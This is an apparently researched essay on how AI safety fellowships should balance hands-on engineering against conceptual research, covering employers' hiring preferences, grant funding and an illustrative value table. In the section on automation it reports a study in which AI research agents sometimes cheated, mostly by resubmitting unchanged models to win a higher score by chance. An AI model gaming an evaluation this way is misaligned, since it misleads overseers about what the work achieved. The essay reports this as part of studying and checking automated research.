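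A reader objected that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The objection is a good one because a Connector who founds an organisation creates jobs for others without filling a vacancy. Kidd gives the founders of two research organisations, Timaeus and Simplex, as examples of Connectors who came through MATS. A few such founders could make up for many theorists who never find work, but they are very hard to identify in advance. The method most interviewees trusted was to have several experts talk with a candidate over a few weeks.

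Most Connectors can also design and run experiments, and they use theory to decide which ones are worth running. A course with no engineering would therefore leave out part of what makes a Connector useful. MATS decided in 2024 to favour Iterators, partly because they are easier to train and place and because those with enough experience can often do a Connector's job.

Employers' preferences had changed only slightly by the end of 2025. In MATS's second set of interviews, technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, although most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. In January 2026, Kidd said of Connectors that "no one is hiring these people", because people who are good at the work are already well known and often lead organisations. Competition for the other jobs is growing. Kidd estimates the field's growth at about 25% a year, while applications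 to MATS grow by 40% to 70%.

The shortage of Amplifiers may be a better reason to cut some of the coding. In spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which both run fellowships, expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year and programmes for other roles to train about 300. They reported that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, whereas a vacancy for a programme manager or similar generalist often attracts hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five are qualified. They were launching a residency for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. Kidd independently expects Amplifiers to become the most wanted type within a year or two.

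Teaching management would probably improve fellows' job prospects more than it would limit transfer, because someone who can run a research team can also run a product team.

### Large grants and small ones

Independent researchers don't need an employer, but they still need grants. Funding for AI safety has grown rapidly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

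Some of this money could pay for theory. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, an organisation for "rigorous alignment research" led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient also gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Both organisations are new, but they could offer theorists the kind of salaried post that was rare in 2024.

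Individuals have far fewer places to apply. The Long-Term Future Fund is closing because its managers decided to step back. EA Funds, its parent organisation, says the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000. EA Funds has launched a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million. At MATS's current stipend of $6,400 a month, that would support about 13 people for a year.

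Other funders also make small grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that Manifund will give away about $6 million in 2026 and BlueDot Impact about $4 million, but those grants also go to new projects and organisations. If a programme trained 30 people for independent research, paying them all the MATS stipend for one year would cost $2.3 million, excluding computing. Training that many people without also raising money for their grants would be unwise.

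Small grants are scarce partly because funders lack the staff to assess them. A small grant can take nearly as much work to assess as a large one, so a funder trying to give away $1 billion has little reason to make many small ones. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says the funder closed a request for proposals because its staff needed the time to fill gaps for which it hadn't received good applications.

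EA Funds warns that people who can't get funding in time may choose a doctorate or a secure job that does less good. If some of those secure jobs are in capabilities, a course in independent research could push people towards the work it was meant to steer them away from. Even those who get grants may need an Iterator's skills. Funders told yams and colleagues in 2024 that they wanted more proposals in a few established research directions and fewer speculative new agendas.

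### Mentors, feedback and engineering

Teaching conceptual research also takes more of senior researchers' time. ARENA was able to teach 29 people in early 2026 with a head teaching assistant and five others who rotated, because participants spend most of each day on written exercises. Written exercises can teach someone to prove a theorem, but they are much less effective at teaching someone which question to ask. Yams and colleagues found that Connectors develop by debating their ideas with a wide range of experts, most of whom have little time to spare. They concluded that training many Connectors this way would take a lot of resources and produce few results along the way.

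Those experts are still scarce, and Kidd mentioned OpenAI managers with 10 to 20 people under them. Thirty new theorists would need many hours of conversation with such people, whereas 30 new Iterators could learn a good deal from their own experiments.

Experiments also provide faster and clearer feedback. Someone who trains a probe can find out the same day whether it detects a dangerous request. Testing a theory of how a far more intelligent system would behave may take years, and yams and colleagues warned that many Connectors build models of AI risk that evidence can't yet correct. Mentors can point out bad arguments, but they disagree about which arguments are bad.

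This makes theorists harder to hire as well as to train. Employers told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A theory fellow will usually have even less to show after three months, so the employer would have to rely on the mentor's opinion or wait.

Some safety research would not happen without engineers. In a comment on the 2024 study, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that the team's paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which used sparse autoencoders to find concepts inside a commercial model, would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. If every fellowship had taught only theory, safety researchers would probably have fewer tools such as Petri, which came out of Anthropic's fellowship. The labs would still have found engineers for their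 products.

MATS's proposal to let fellows practise on large shared codebases would move training away from a conceptual or independent curriculum. Employers had already described the problem in 2024, when yams and colleagues wrote that many developers would "risk drowning" in a frontier lab's code. This practice would probably carry over to product work better than anything ARENA teaches, even if the codebase belonged to a safety organisation.

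### How automation changes the value of what fellows learn

These drawbacks could change in a few years if AI systems take over the hands-on work. The organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They had found that experienced engineers got more out of AI coding tools than beginners did. Experienced engineers noticed when the tools produced badly designed code, while beginners often accepted it and someone had to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to pay more for people who could choose promising research questions (*research taste*) and who could direct and check AI systems.

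Employers' forecasts deserve some caution. In 2024, interviewees disagreed about which kinds of researcher the field would need next. MATS has not formally checked how accurate that year's report was, although one of its staff thought it got the general direction right.

There is now better evidence than forecasts for one kind of work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of language models. Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow. The study covered ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see each other's results. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip,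 checked the score and tried again.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the training had closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to 1.0. For each fault, Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, rather than its ordinary average of 53%. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. A monitor blocked any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.

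On all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

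The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, but the researchers could not test theirs. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well partly by luck. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for methods from six researchers. But the 85% averages the agents' final results, after many attempts in each run, while the 20% averages everything the researchers proposed. Researchers at frontier labs, with more time and better incentives, might also have had stronger ideas.

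Even so, the agents did much of an Iterator's job cheaply and without supervision. Anthropic had reported a similar success earlier in 2026, on the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. If these results hold up, the ability to fine-tune a small model and improve its score will soon be worth less to safety teams and everyone else.

The agents depended on people to choose the faults and supply good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should keep doing this, let agents search for methods, and then refine what the agents find. People also have to check for cheating. A monitor and a second review found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly where an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. So the evaluation skills that fellows learn may stay valuable longer than the fine-tuning skills. They also transfer most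 directly to product work, so a course that adapted to automation by emphasizing them could become more useful to product teams.

The study gives less support to the idea that automation will make Connectors more valuable. The 30 further runs in which each agent started from one of the researchers' ideas went no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But an idea for fixing a fault that a benchmark already measures is much narrower than a new research agenda, and the agents in both groups had read the same literature.

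Connectors are most likely to be useful on problems that nobody can yet measure, where an agent would have no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, argues that alignment research includes many such tasks. Someone has to be able to judge this work, because automated researchers could make mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, and everyone would then wrongly believe the next system was safe. Kidd adds that if AI systems can one day do decades of research in a short time, they will need well-developed theories to start from, so even very slow theoretical projects may be worth beginning now.

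Automation also reduces the benefit of leaving engineering out of a programme. A theorist who can ask an AI agent to write and run the training code may not need ten weeks of self-study before contributing to capabilities work.

### Three curricula for 30 people

Suppose a funder can pay for 30 places and has to choose between a hands-on course, a conceptual course and a mixture of the two. We invented the placement numbers below, assuming that the hands-on course leads to the most safety jobs, as employers' current preferences suggest, and also to the most capabilities jobs. We count people with no placement as neither a benefit nor a harm, and assume for now that the course caused every placement.

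Let r be h/g from the break-even condition, the harm one capabilities researcher does divided by the good one safety researcher does. A course that places s people in safety work and c in capabilities work is then worth s − r × c, in units of the good one safety researcher does.

| Course | Safety | Capabilities | No placement | Value if r = 0.1 | Value if r = 1 | Value if r = 4 | Value if r = 7 |
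|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on | 18 | 3 | 9 | 17.7 | 15 | 6 | −3 |
| Mixed | 15 | 2 | 13 | 14.8 | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Conceptual | 9 | 1 | 20 | 8.9 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The hands-on course is best if r is below 3, the mixed course if r is between 3 and 6, and the conceptual course if r is above 6. Kidd's estimates of r are 0.1 and 0.01. At either value, the difference in capabilities placements hardly matters, so the funder should choose the course that adds the most to safety research.

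That need not be the hands-on course, because the table treats all safety researchers as equally valuable. If r is 0.1, the conceptual course is better than the hands-on course once each safety researcher it produces does about twice as much good as one from the hands-on course. For the mixed course, each needs to do only about 20% more good. Someone who agrees with AFFINE that the field lacks good concepts might easily accept either figure, but someone who shares Kidd's doubts about theory would not.

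The assumption that the course caused every placement matters just as much. Suppose ten of the 18 people on the hands-on course would have learned the material and found safety jobs without it. The course then adds only eight people to safety, while the conceptual course adds nine if none of its placements would have happened otherwise. This difference is plausible if the hands-on course admits programmers already committed to safety and the conceptual course recruits mathematicians who had never considered it.

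Spillover from safety research also strengthens the case for the conceptual course. If each hands-on safety researcher does a quarter as much harm as a capabilities researcher, and theorists do none, the conceptual course becomes the better choice when r is above about 1.4, compared with 4.5 without spillover. A funder who thinks the two kinds of researcher matter about equally would still narrowly prefer the hands-on course, but small changes to the placement numbers could reverse that.

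The conceptual course could lose its advantage if people who can't find safety jobs eventually take capabilities jobs instead, which was the original worry about fellowships. The table assumes that people with no placement do no harm. If a fifth of them took capabilities jobs, the hands-on course would send an average of 4.8 people into capabilities, the mixed course 4.6 and the conceptual course 5. The conceptual course would then be the worst of the three for any value of r, because it would add the fewest people to safety and the most to capabilities.

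Theorists might move into capabilities or product work less often than engineers because they have fewer of the skills that labs want. But many of them would be strong mathematicians, and someone without a job could easily spend ten weeks learning those skills. A funder who prefers the conceptual course could reduce this risk by offering 15 places instead of 30 and using the savings to help pay for the graduates' first years of research.
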